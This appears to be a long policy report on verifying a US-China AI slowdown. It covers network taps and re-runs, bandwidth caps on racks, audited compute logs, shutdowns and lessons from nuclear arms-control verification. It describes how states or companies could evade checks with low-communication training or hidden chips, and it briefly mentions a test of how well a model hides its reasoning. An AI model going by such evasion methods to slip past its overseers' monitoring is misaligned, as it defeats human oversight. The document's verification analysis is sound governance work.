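Scott Alexander, who wrote that description and some of the plan, says the monitoring technology for whitesites "would take 1-2 years to have ready." He follows the field and has recommended grants to organizations building the technology. But his post is a personal opinion that the AI Futures Project hasn't endorsed, and "ready" could mean anything from a tested prototype to a warehouse full of equipment.

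The scenario's dates leave some time for this work. If it began in January 2027 and took the full two years, it would end in January 2029, the year of the agreement. Data centers could run as usual until then. However, the authors want governments to adopt something like Plan A soon, because they don't know how much time remains. If a deal were signed in 2027, the two governments would have to decide what to do with their data centers until the equipment was ready.

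One to two years is also shorter than the nearly three years that the 2026 pilots suggest for a system that covers only inference. Secrecy may explain part of the difference. Cankaya's design and the Oxford one both include extensive measures to hide the inspected party's models and methods from the verifier. Under Plan A, companies would publish how they train their models, so a tap or an audit room could leak fewer secrets, though it would still have to protect customers' conversations. A treaty that lets each side keep its research secret should allow more time to build verification.

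Plan A makes demanding political assumptions. The American government makes only good decisions, by the authors' choice. China acts in its own interest, and the authors think it would agree to the deal because it shares some of the same fears and, being behind, would be better off with an enforced tie. Kokotajlo expects that running the agreement would take hundreds of officials in each government, talking to one another constantly, much as American and Soviet staffs did during the Second World War, in addition to the engineers and inspectors.

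Money is less of an obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center. Cankaya expects governments and companies to balk at a 10% increase.

The plan is more optimistic about finding chips. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, because they can use sales records and large data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI's public research, discussed in the first section, traced about 78% of frontier chips to their owners but located the buildings for only 15%. Governments can demand records that researchers can't see, so they may be able to reach 98.5%, but nobody has done it.

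If the search found 98.5% of today's 20.2 million frontier chips, about 300,000 would be missing. The AI Futures Project calculates that a cheater would need more than a decade to turn a hidden share of that size into a decisive lead. If the search found only 90%, the cheater would have about two million chips, and the agreement would be safe for a much shorter time.

### Approved models first, training later

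Inference-only verification means checking that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. Lui (2026) points out in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that Plan A would install this first and verified training later. The research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* also recommends an inference-only retrofit as the first demonstration.

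Training has the difficulties described in the previous section, and an inspector would also need far more data to re-run it than to re-run an answer. For an answer, the inspector needs only the approved model and the customer's request, and even a million-token request takes up only about two megabytes.

To re-run a training step, the inspector needs the partly trained model from the start of that step and the running averages that the training program keeps for every weight. For a model with a trillion weights, these can take up ten terabytes, five million times the size of the request. No one can have approved the partly trained model in advance, because it didn't exist an hour earlier, and each step starts from a different one.

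Training checks also need more judgment. A computer checking whether a training run follows the rules has to determine what the code does, even if a cheater has disguised it, and recognize forbidden methods that nobody outside the company has seen.

Inspectors can also make a data center bad at training while leaving it good at inference. Data centers normally have two networks. The back-end network lets racks exchange the adjustments they make to a model during training, and the front-end network carries requests and answers. Plan A would physically remove the back-end network. The front-end network is fast enough to replace it, so inspectors would have to limit that one too.

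If each rack were capped at ten megabytes per second, it could still send more than 1,600 answers every second, assuming 1,000 words and six kilobytes per answer. But one full set of adjustments to a trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours to send, while ordinary training sends a set every few seconds.

A cheater would use a training method that communicates less. One such method, SparseLoCo, lets each group of chips train its own copy of the model for 30 steps and then compresses the accumulated changes to 1/146 of their size. For a trillion-weight model, the compressed changes would still be about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes to send under the cap. If the 30 steps take five minutes, the run would take about ten times as long as without the cap.

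A tenfold slowdown might not satisfy a worried rival, and better compression would make the slowdown smaller. But the largest model trained with SparseLoCo so far had 72 billion weights, and its training used about 20 copies. A cheater training a frontier model would have to coordinate thousands of copies, and nobody knows how well that works. The cap would also be much too low for racks that generate video, so inspectors would need to treat those racks separately.

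Regular memory wipes would close more of the gap. If inspectors wiped every rack and reloaded the approved model once a day, a cheater would lose any training progress since the last wipe that hadn't already been sent elsewhere. But wiping is slow, and an early test by Amodo apparently took about 24 hours on one rack and still left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Keeping the storage drives outside the racks might cut the time to less than an hour.

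The zero-knowledge proofs described in the previous section may also help. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a new system for producing them. Anthropic lists checking compliance with pacing rules among the possible uses. Like re-runs, the proofs can't show what the rest of the company's chips were doing, so the verifier would still need the bandwidth caps or the wipes.

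### Lui's objection

Elizabeth Lui warns against putting all or most of the field's technical and political bets on inference-only verification. She doesn't think it is useless, and she doesn't want researchers to drop it and rush into verifying training.

Under her definitions, inference-only checks could support a coordinated global pause on training. Verified training is technically harder, but it would let some training continue under agreed limits. If only the inference checks exist when governments negotiate, they will have to choose between banning all training at monitored sites and having no reliable check on training.

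A total ban is a lot to ask because it would stop companies from updating old models, fixing safety problems that need retraining and building small models for medicine. Every company that wants an exemption would have a reasonable case, and each exemption would create a site that inspectors can't check.

Another problem is technical: a good deal of modern training consists of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, and the training program then adjusts the model toward the best ones. A monitored data center could produce those answers with an approved model and pass every re-run. If a cheater then copied the answers to a few thousand hidden chips, those chips would only have to do the adjusting, and the hidden project would get most of its computing from a site that had passed inspection.

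The best defense of Plan A is that checking inference is only its first step. The plan needs something that works early, and the equipment would carry over to checks on training, which also need taps, guards and trusted computers. A government that waited until training could be verified before signing anything would have no agreement in the meantime.

The plan's dates weaken this reply. The US and China sign in 2029, and in the early 2030s they start training more capable models together under a shared ceiling, which they raise in step. Training verification would therefore have to work within one to four years of the signing. It is harder to build than inference verification, so engineers would have to start on both before the deal. It is sensible to install inference checks first, but funding them first and leaving training verification for later would put Plan A behind schedule.

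### Logging what the chips do

Compute audits require much less equipment. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their computing between uses, and that an independent auditor check the figures. The companies would then shift computing from capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, to serving customers and to safety research.

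The company starts by logging how many chip-hours every job used, on what type of chip and when. For research jobs, it also records the job's owner, its code and data, and any further jobs or AI agents that it started. For inference, the company records the model, the account that made the request and whether anyone later used the output for training.

Next, the company converts all the chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. If a newer chip is three times as fast, 1,000 hours on it count as 3,000. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Any job that helps capabilities at all counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. A test that measures how well a model hides its reasoning might be pure safety research, but if engineers can also use it to learn which training recipe works best, it counts as capabilities work.

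The company also estimates how much of its computing stood idle, and it might publish the totals every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of what the disclosure could look like before and after a company slows down:

| Use of computing | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer requests later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer requests | 19% | 51% |
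| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Programs that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Each report would also describe around 30 of the supposedly harmless research projects, picked at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a company had mislabeled 10% of that computing, 30 picks would include at least one mislabeled project 96% of the time. If it had mislabeled 2%, the chance would be 45%. The check only works if readers can recognize a mislabeled project from its description.

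Dean and Larsen say this baseline is "not sufficiently robust to verify an AI slowdown." The company writes its own logs and has a strong reason to falsify them once a limit is in force. It could rent computing power elsewhere and omit it from the logs. It could also use chips that it reports as idle, although an auditor with the electricity bills might notice.

When capabilities research is rationed, researchers will come to see more and more of their projects as safety work, so some of the misclassification wouldn't require lying. Dean and Larsen also worry about executives who deceive the auditor and about conspiracies that the executives don't know about. They want companies to disclose the figures first in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and then, as soon as possible, through a channel with real legal liability, such as financial filings.

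The AI Futures Project wants audits anyway because, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a company can get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. This includes rules that don't mention computing, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally. Lifland concludes that nearly every plan short of shutting off the chips needs an account of what all the chips are doing.

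### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen estimate that extra auditing measures could "limit error to ~6%," even when companies are trying hard to cheat. This estimate does not come from a test. The headline figure can also be read in two ways, which lead to very different rules.

A company with the equivalent of one million H100s could use at most 150,000 of them for capabilities research under a rule that capped such research at 15% of its compute.

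- If the error is 6% of all the company's computing, the company could use another 60,000 chips without the auditor noticing. Its real share would be 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows.
- If the error is 6% of the capabilities figure, the company could hide only 9,000 chips, for a real share of 15.9%.

Even with the larger error, the cap would still be a meaningful limit, since the company in the example above used 66% before the rule. A domestic regulator could allow for the error by setting the cap lower. But for a treaty between rivals, 60,000 undetected chips at each large company would be far too many.

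In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap beginning in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They assume that start date, about six weeks after they published the proposal, only to estimate the delay, so it doesn't indicate how long it would take to train auditors and link up the logs.

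Basic logging could plausibly start within a few months, because companies already track who uses their chips to schedule jobs and bill customers. The measures behind the 6% figure would take longer, because auditors would have to find out whether those measures work when a company resists.

Larsen and Dean expect a year's delay to be too short to prevent disaster. They would use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or the MIRI draft treaty described in the first section. A year would cover the lower end of Alexander's estimate for the monitoring technology but not the upper end. Larsen and Dean warn that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

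### Switching the chips off

If two governments wanted to stop training tomorrow, they would have to do it without any of these tools. In the 2026 survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, reasons that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centers could turn back on once the verification tools were ready.

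A shutdown is easy to check because inspectors only need to know that the chips have no power, not what they are computing. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, a data center with 200,000 chips draws 200 megawatts, about as much as a small city, and nearly all of it turns into heat. Satellite images can show whether the cooling systems are running, and the power company can measure whether the site is drawing current. On site, inspectors would count the servers, disconnect the power, seal the doors and put guards or cameras on the backup generators.

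The owners could power down within hours, but inspectors would need longer to confirm it. If the agreement covered 500 large sites and 50 teams each spent two days per site, the inspections would take 20 days. Recruiting the teams and negotiating access to military sites could easily take longer than that, so one to three months is a reasonable guess for the whole job. Including small sites would add time, and hidden chips would remain a problem, as under every other option.

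Leaving the world's 20.2 million frontier chips idle would cost their owners about $150 billion a year. The chips are worth about $600 billion at $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues used for an H100, and the estimate assumes that they are useful for four years. It leaves out the buildings, the lost sales and the harm to everyone who depends on the services.

Most of this cost would come from shutting down uses that a treaty against training doesn't need to stop, such as customer service chatbots, because inspectors can't tell them apart from training without better tools. If the tools took two years to finish, the idle chips alone would cost about $300 billion. The hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion. A government that thinks there is even a one-in-ten chance it will need such a treaty could justify paying for the equipment now.

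A cheaper middle option, as in the MIRI draft, is to limit the fast links and switch off only the chips that inspectors can't verify, so other data centers could keep serving customers. Removing the back-end cables requires screwdrivers and guards, and an inspector can see that the cables are gone. This wouldn't stop a determined government, but it could be ready years before a tested recomputation system.

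A shutdown also has a weakness as a long-term arrangement, because the owner of a sealed data center can break the seals and be back at full power within days. The other side would know at once but have little time to respond. Kokotajlo wants any data centers built after a deal to be destroyed if the deal collapses, so that neither side can resume the race with more computing power than it had at the start, but few governments would readily agree to this.

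### What each option could support

How strong a check has to be depends on who might cheat. A regulator who suspects a company can subpoena its records, protect its whistleblowers and prosecute its executives. None of these powers works against a foreign government, which could also choose the auditor.

| | Domestic rule | Trial between states | Treaty between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Audited compute logs** | Good enough, if false reports carry legal penalties | Useful as a common format for declarations | Too weak on their own |
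| **Inference-only checks** | Probably more than a regulator needs | Suitable for one or two sites per country | Could support a pause on training, once installed widely and combined with a search for hidden chips |
| **Chips switched off** | Possible for a company that refuses an audit | Simple to rehearse at one site | Could hold for months in an emergency |

Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. For example, he suggests a rule that would reserve 80% of computing for customers and leave 20% for research. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise recommends that domestic pacing become international as early as possible.

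There is public support for a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. But a domestic rule can't last long if a rival keeps going. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response to Anthropic's chief executive, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international deal would probably be necessary.

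American audits would give China little reason for confidence, because the figures would come from American companies and be checked by American auditors under American law. The audits could still shorten the work on a treaty, because companies would already have the complete job logs that a verifier needs before it can choose which jobs to re-run. The two governments would also have a worked-out definition of capabilities research.

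A limited trial could begin before the US or China had decided on a treaty. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly. Each country could open one commercial data center that runs only published models, so that a leak would do little harm. Inspectors from both sides would remove the back-end cables, install taps and re-run samples for six months. They would learn how often honest work fails a check. They would also learn how long it takes to settle disputes over failures, which no laboratory can measure alone.

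## How long nuclear verification took to build and be accepted

A trial at one data center per country would test the equipment. Each government would then have to decide whether to rely on the results for its security. Nuclear arms control offers the best record of how long that decision takes. In one case, inspectors started work a month after the treaty took effect. In another, governments built prototypes but have never used them under a treaty.

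| Tool | First work | Trials | Use under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic monitoring of underground tests | 1959 | 1988 | Treaty signed in 1974, in force from December 1990 |
| Inspectors at missile factory gates | Years before the 1987 treaty | Practice inspections in early 1988 | From July 1988 |
| Devices that check a warhead without revealing its design | 1980s | Prototypes by 2002, exercises in 2008 and 2009 | None |

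### Underground tests: 1959 to 1990

An underground nuclear explosion sends out waves that seismometers can record thousands of kilometers away. In 1959 the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, started Project Vela to detect nuclear tests underground, in the air and in space. The first Vela satellites reached orbit in October 1963, about a week after a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater took effect. Getting the satellites into orbit took four years, and the United States could do it without any other country's permission.

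The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, partly because weak ones are hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections of suspicious tremors each year, but the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. In July 1974 the two governments signed a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but it didn't enter into force for another 16 years.

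Part of the delay was technical. Seismologists estimate the size, or yield, of an explosion from the magnitude of its waves, using a formula roughly like this:

magnitude = *a* + 0.8 × log₁₀(yield)

The number *a* depends on the rock. Hot rock deep beneath the Nevada test site absorbs more of the waves than the colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looked bigger than an equal one in Nevada. If the difference added 0.3 to the magnitude, an analyst using the Nevada formula would mistake a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons for an illegal one of about 360. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of likely violations, while many American seismologists thought the formula overestimated Soviet yields.

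Data from a few explosions of known size at each site would have settled much of this argument. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after both sides ratified it, and its critics in Washington didn't want to ratify it until they trusted the measurements.

The American and Soviet governments overcame this with the Joint Verification Experiment. In August 1988, about a year after they agreed to try it, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada. In September, American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. One method calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable in a hole near the bomb. The governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

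So most of the 16 years was political delay. The scientists did disagree about yields, but they could have run a joint experiment much earlier if their governments had let them. Mikhail Gorbachev's willingness to allow American inspectors on Soviet soil probably mattered more than any improvement in seismometers.

Governments can also build a monitoring system before its treaty enters into force. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests still hasn't entered into force, but its organization has spent more than two decades building a planned network of 300 sensor stations. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that verification cost about $100 million in 2020 and that the network detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

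### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, a banned missile, and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. American inspectors therefore moved in next to the factory. They stopped every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, measured its cargo and sometimes looked inside. Soviet inspectors did the same at a privately owned rocket plant in Utah.

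The treaty took effect on June 1, 1988, and the gate monitoring began in July. The United States had set up an inspection agency in January, and its staff practiced at American sites before leaving for the Soviet Union. Inspectors were at work about seven months after the treaty was signed.

Baker found that inspections under this treaty and its successors relied mainly on two simple methods, counting and measuring lengths. More complicated equipment took longer to introduce. An X-ray machine for looking inside missile canisters didn't begin operating at Votkinsk until early 1990. The Soviet Union then objected to how the Americans planned to use it, and briefly sent missiles out without a scan.

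Nearly all of the delay was political and came before the signing. Inspectors could have counted and measured missiles in 1972, when the two countries signed their first agreements on nuclear arms, but the Soviet government refused inspections because it feared espionage. The treaties of that period relied on satellites and other intelligence.

### A warhead behind an information barrier

Missiles are easier to verify than warheads, because an inspector who opened a warhead to check it would learn how to build one. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) that followed limited long-range weapons, but nobody verified that the warheads were dismantled. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, calls this a serious drawback.

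An inspector could instead measure the radiation that escapes through the casing. But when British scientists did this with their own warheads, they concluded that the raw measurements might reveal parts of the design (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, 2010).

An information barrier hides those measurements. It consists of a radiation detector and a computer, which compares the readings with public limits that both sides have agreed on. The inspector sees only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.

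The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed a barrier of this kind in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from September 1996 to September 2002. It checked three things about a sealed container:

1. The container holds plutonium.
2. The plutonium has at most one part of the isotope plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as weapons material does.
3. The mass of the plutonium is above an agreed minimum.

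Suppose the container holds four kilograms and the agreed minimum is two. From the green light, the inspector learns only that there are at least two kilograms. But an inspector who could change the minimum between measurements would soon learn the actual mass. Each answer would halve the range of possible masses, so ten answers would narrow it by a factor of about 1,000. The parties therefore have to fix the limits in advance.

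Even with a perfect barrier, inspectors could not have confirmed that each object came from a warhead. The parties considered verifying this but decided that it posed too great a risk to their secrets, so they settled for confirming that the container held the right kind and amount of plutonium.

### What stopped the Trilateral Initiative

Thomas Shea, who led the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that Russia and the United States had almost settled a model agreement for the inspections by November 2001. The new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested and ended the project. In its final report, the working group found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the inspections.

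Cliff and colleagues describe a less finished system. The parties still hadn't settled how an inspector could be sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment. If the IAEA built it, the two governments might need up to 18 months to review it. If the governments built it, the IAEA could take some copies away to examine and seal the rest, which the working group thought was more practical. The parties also hadn't decided how to resolve a red light, or what one would mean for the containers that inspectors had already passed.

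The two countries also disagreed on practical matters. The United States wanted to submit whole plutonium cores, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement and didn't get it.

The technical work took about six years and produced a demonstrated prototype, with some important questions still open. The rest of the delay is political and hasn't ended. Scientists demonstrated another prototype in 2009. Shea thought that Russia and the United States could negotiate agreements within a few months if they wanted to, and Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still serve as a basis.

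Britain started studying warhead verification in 1998 and began working with Norway in 2007. The two countries designed an information barrier together, and each built one. They then held exercises in December 2008 and June 2009, in which inspectors followed a mock weapon through its dismantlement.

To avoid spreading secrets, they put radioactive cobalt in the mock weapon instead of plutonium, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The barrier only had to recognize the cobalt, and nobody tried to cheat. After 11 years, Britain had good evidence that two friendly countries could design such equipment together, but little evidence that the equipment would work against a hostile country.

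### Why protecting the secrets took so long

An information barrier has to satisfy both the warhead's owner, who worries that it will leak the warhead's design, and the inspector, who worries that it will give a passing result whatever is in the container. Each would like to build the device and let nobody else touch it.

Examining the device afterward helps, but a computer that has handled secret measurements may still contain some of them. In the British-Norwegian design, inspectors could therefore examine every module after use except the one that processed the data, which a cheater would gain the most from altering. To compensate, the designers used simple commercial parts and let inspectors ask for any module to be swapped for a spare before the measurement.

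Testing is slow for the same reason. The people who most need convincing can't check the light against the contents of a real warhead. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, from the Arms Control Association, concludes that inspectors have to accept some uncertainty because no government will allow a warhead to be opened for comparison.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was another obstacle. It forbids countries with nuclear weapons from helping others acquire them, so accidentally leaking weapons information to an international inspector could violate it.

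The AI designs in earlier sections face most of these problems. An audit room or a shared data center is an information barrier for models and data. It holds far more secrets than a box that measures plutonium, and its chips are much harder to inspect than the parts of the British-Norwegian device. But AI engineers can use hash commitments to fingerprint models and data, which nobody can do for a warhead.

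### Weak systems came first

Baker, who later led the RAND study of the six layers, found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. Inspectors checked research reactors before they checked all of a country's nuclear facilities, and intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

From the 1970s, the IAEA inspected the facilities that countries declared. No country is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from one of them, but Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the inspections missed. After Iraq came close to building a bomb, governments negotiated stronger rules to close this gap. The IAEA began to apply them in the late 1990s, about 25 years after the original inspections began. Under these rules, inspectors can visit a much wider range of places with 24 hours' notice.

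An early AI agreement would probably have the same gap, because most of the designs don't search for covert compute. Baker recommends starting with a limited system anyway, provided it gives inspectors flexible powers and uses methods that can scale up quickly. That is sensible as long as governments don't treat the first version as strong enough for a high-stakes treaty.

### Before governments could rely on AI checks

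The two countries would first need a joint test, and the 1988 experiment is a good model. Engineers from both countries would install the same taps and audit rooms in each other's data centers, run work whose true nature both sides know, and check the equipment's readings. Some of that work should deliberately break the rules.

The Institute for Progress proposes a competition to rehearse this. Each team would receive a small cluster of AI chips, sign mock agreements on how to use it, and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. Red teams in other pilots attack a particular device, but these teams would also have to run work that follows the agreements and judge whether other teams' work does. The think tank suggests that national AI institutes could take part. If Chinese teams joined, their government would have its own evidence about what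 the equipment can do.

Each government's security agencies would also have to approve the equipment, since it might leak secrets they are responsible for protecting. Norwegian experts who reviewed Britain's research thought that governments are more likely to accept equipment that is simple, familiar and passive. Unlike a glass splitter on a cable, an audit room full of advanced chips doesn't meet that standard, so the agencies should review it as early as possible.

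If the agencies took the 18 months that the IAEA's equipment might have needed, a device finished in January 2029 would get approval in July 2030. A design change near the end could force them to start again. The Norwegian reviewers considered it extremely important to involve the other side's experts early in the design, because a government that doesn't see a device until it is finished has to review everything at once.

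Inspectors also need a legal right to enter. The Utah plant is a precedent for letting a rival's inspectors monitor private property in the United States. But AI companies hold their customers' data as well as their own secrets, so a treaty would have to override some contracts and privacy rules. Baker lists privacy rights and the wish to avoid new legislation among the pressures that shaped nuclear negotiations.

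Even access for a country's own officials can be slow. The SAFE AI Act, a draft US law, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its three sponsors published an outline on November 19, 2026, and were still asking experts for comments on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the power to halt a dangerous model would apply almost at once (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would start in July 2028, even though it requires no new hardware and no agreement with China.

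The inspectors could be ready sooner, if the INF Treaty is a guide. But that treaty allowed up to 30 inspectors to live at a single factory gate in each country. At 30 per site, 50 data centers would need 1,500 inspectors. The Institute for Progress estimates that, on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification technology. Most inspectors wouldn't need to be researchers, since much of the job is guarding doors and checking seals, but each site would need a few people who understand the equipment.

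Finally, the governments would need a procedure for disputed findings, which the Trilateral Initiative never produced. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of secretly testing a missile that broke the INF Treaty. Russia denied it, and the argument continued until the United States withdrew in 2019. An AI company could train several generations of models in those five years. An AI treaty should therefore set deadlines in days for settling disputes and require the owner to switch off the suspect chips while experts repeat the check. To prevent abuse, it could limit how many chips one side can make the other switch off at a time.

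The procedure also has to define how much cheating matters. In the Trilateral Initiative, the working group assumed that the removal of about 1% of the monitored material could signal a strategic change. The group based its sample sizes on that figure but never formally adopted it. One percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would be 202,000, enough to fill a very large data center, so a treaty on frontier AI would probably need a stricter limit.

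### What Washington and Beijing have begun

The two governments have started to talk, but by early December 2026 neither had publicly announced a joint test of verification equipment or begun to train inspectors for a treaty. Either may be doing related work in secret.

Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the presidents' summit in May 2026. Washington had issued no matching statement when the Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the Chinese announcement gave no details of the agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Neither that goal nor the channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed on in September requires one country to open its data centers to the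 other.

The Institute for Progress wants the US government to use the dialogue to discuss which verification technologies the two sides would use, and whether they would audit each other or bring in a third party. It also recommends that DARPA (formerly ARPA) build complete prototypes, with Project Vela as the precedent. Vela began four years before the 1963 treaty, which is a good argument for funding the work before governments agree on a treaty. When the think tank published its recommendations in August 2026, no organization was responsible for making sure that AI verification tools would be ready when governments needed them.

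Some preparation is happening outside government. Shih and colleagues discuss how Chinese and American researchers could develop verification tools that both countries trust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong complains that American institutions write the safety standards for American companies' products and that outsiders can see little of how those standards are applied. A Chinese security agency would probably object in the same way to monitoring equipment that only Americans had tested.

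The White House has given frontier AI developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. More people should then know how to examine an AI company, but their access will depend on American authority over American firms.

### How far the comparison holds

AI is easier to verify than nuclear weapons in some ways. Its chips come from a few factories, and inspectors can count the chips. Inspectors can also test their methods under realistic conditions, because a published model runs on the same chips as a secret one. The British and Norwegian teams, by contrast, had to use cobalt instead of plutonium. Governments have accepted comparable intrusions before. Nearly all countries tell the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based.

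Baker concludes that the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties could become as manageable as those of nuclear arms control. This would take a lot of preparation, including secure ways to check the hardware without revealing private data, and the conclusion covers only large-scale training on specialized chips. Baker also expects governments to be less willing to pay for verification of AI than of nuclear weapons, at least until they take the risks more seriously.

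The strongest argument against the comparison is that nuclear violations leave physical traces. IAEA inspectors found particles of processed uranium at three undeclared sites in Iran, and seismometers around the world can record a single large explosion. Developers of a new missile have to test-fly it, and radar can track the flight. AI chips give off heat and draw power, but these signals don't show which model they ran. If someone deletes a forbidden model before inspectors arrive, there may be nothing left to find except logs and fingerprints recorded at the time. A government that starts monitoring late therefore permanently loses evidence of what the chips ran earlier.

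Software also changes much faster than anything nuclear inspectors dealt with. The relationship between an explosion's yield and its seismic waves has not changed since 1974, so decades of research remained useful. An AI company may change its training methods several times during one 18-month equipment review. Governments could limit this problem by reserving the slow review for taps, splitters and other parts with fixed functions, and agreeing on a faster procedure for the software that analyzes the records. The faster procedure would need a deadline for each side's approval, so that neither could stall an update.

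## Why the estimates differ and what could change them

The lead times in the earlier sections run from weeks to almost eight years. The table sets each figure beside what it assumes.

| Tool and source | Time | Counting stops when | Rule checked | Adversary | Effort assumed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security modules on existing chips, Scher and Thiergart | 1–3 years | Modules are on the chips or servers (number not stated) | Any of the three | A state | Strong political will | Judgment |
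| New secure chips, Scher and Thiergart | 2–5 years | They dominate the world's stock | Any of the three | A state | Strong political will | Judgment |
| Changes to all leading AI chips, Petrie and Aarne | 1–4 years | The new chips are on sale | Any of the three | A state | Chip designers cooperate | Judgment, with reports of Nvidia's schedules |
| Recording devices and a shared data center, Harack and colleagues | 1 year, or 1–3 for wider coverage | A few key sites have checks | Any of the three | A state | Crash program by rival governments | Literature and informal talks with experts |
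| Plan A's monitoring, Alexander in Astral Codex Ten | 1–2 years | It is "ready" (not defined) | Approved models first | A state that publishes its training methods | Not stated | Judgment |
| Taps and re-runs, extrapolated from the 2026 pilots | Nearly 3 years | The first large sites have them | Approved models | A state | Close to today's | Rough schedule |
| Taps and re-runs, Cankaya | Weeks or months | They are installed (counting from a finished design) | Any of the three | A state | Suppliers stock the parts | Design requirement |
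| Audited logs, as Dean and Larsen propose | A few months | Companies publish figures | A cap on research computing | A company | Companies cooperate | Judgment |

None of these figures comes from an engineering plan that lists every task. The table omits Baker and colleagues because they gave no date.

### Where people stop counting

The estimates differ mostly because they use different starting points and endpoints. If the research and testing that Cankaya's estimate of weeks or months leaves out took 18 months, the total would be about a year and a half to two years.

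The same effect applies to new chips, at the other end of the range. A verifier that wanted to equip only a few sites could wait one to four years for the first secure chips, instead of up to 7.9 years for them to replace the old ones.

If every estimate ran from the decision to build until the equipment worked at the first few large data centers, the estimates for retrofits would all fall between one and three years. Alexander's one to two years fits that range if "ready" means installed. If it means tested, manufacture and installation might add another year, for a total of two to three years.

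The one-year and three-year estimates reflect a real disagreement. Harack and colleagues get one year by assuming that rival governments cooperate on a crash program, while the pilots show what a small field can do on small budgets. Forecasters also have to guess how often a red team will send a device back to its designers. And some of the experts behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's range thought that building verification into chips was impossible, a view that can't be reconciled with a two-year estimate by changing the endpoint.

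### Which assumptions matter most

Nobody has measured how much time each assumption adds, so this ranking is a judgment.

Waiting for new chips to replace old ones adds the most time, because the old ones stay useful for years. Chips that can only do inference would require the same wait, but they would have to be developed first. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing and testing them would take two years or more before mass production begins.

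Secrecy comes second, although it could matter more than the choice of chips. If both sides insist on hiding everything, the system may need a shared data center that nobody yet knows how to secure. Scher and Thiergart expect that learning how could take years of collaboration. Leaks are a problem for simpler designs too, because network traffic that helps an inspector would also be valuable to a spy. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* lists what this traffic could prove, such as whether a developer submitted its real model or a decoy for safety tests.

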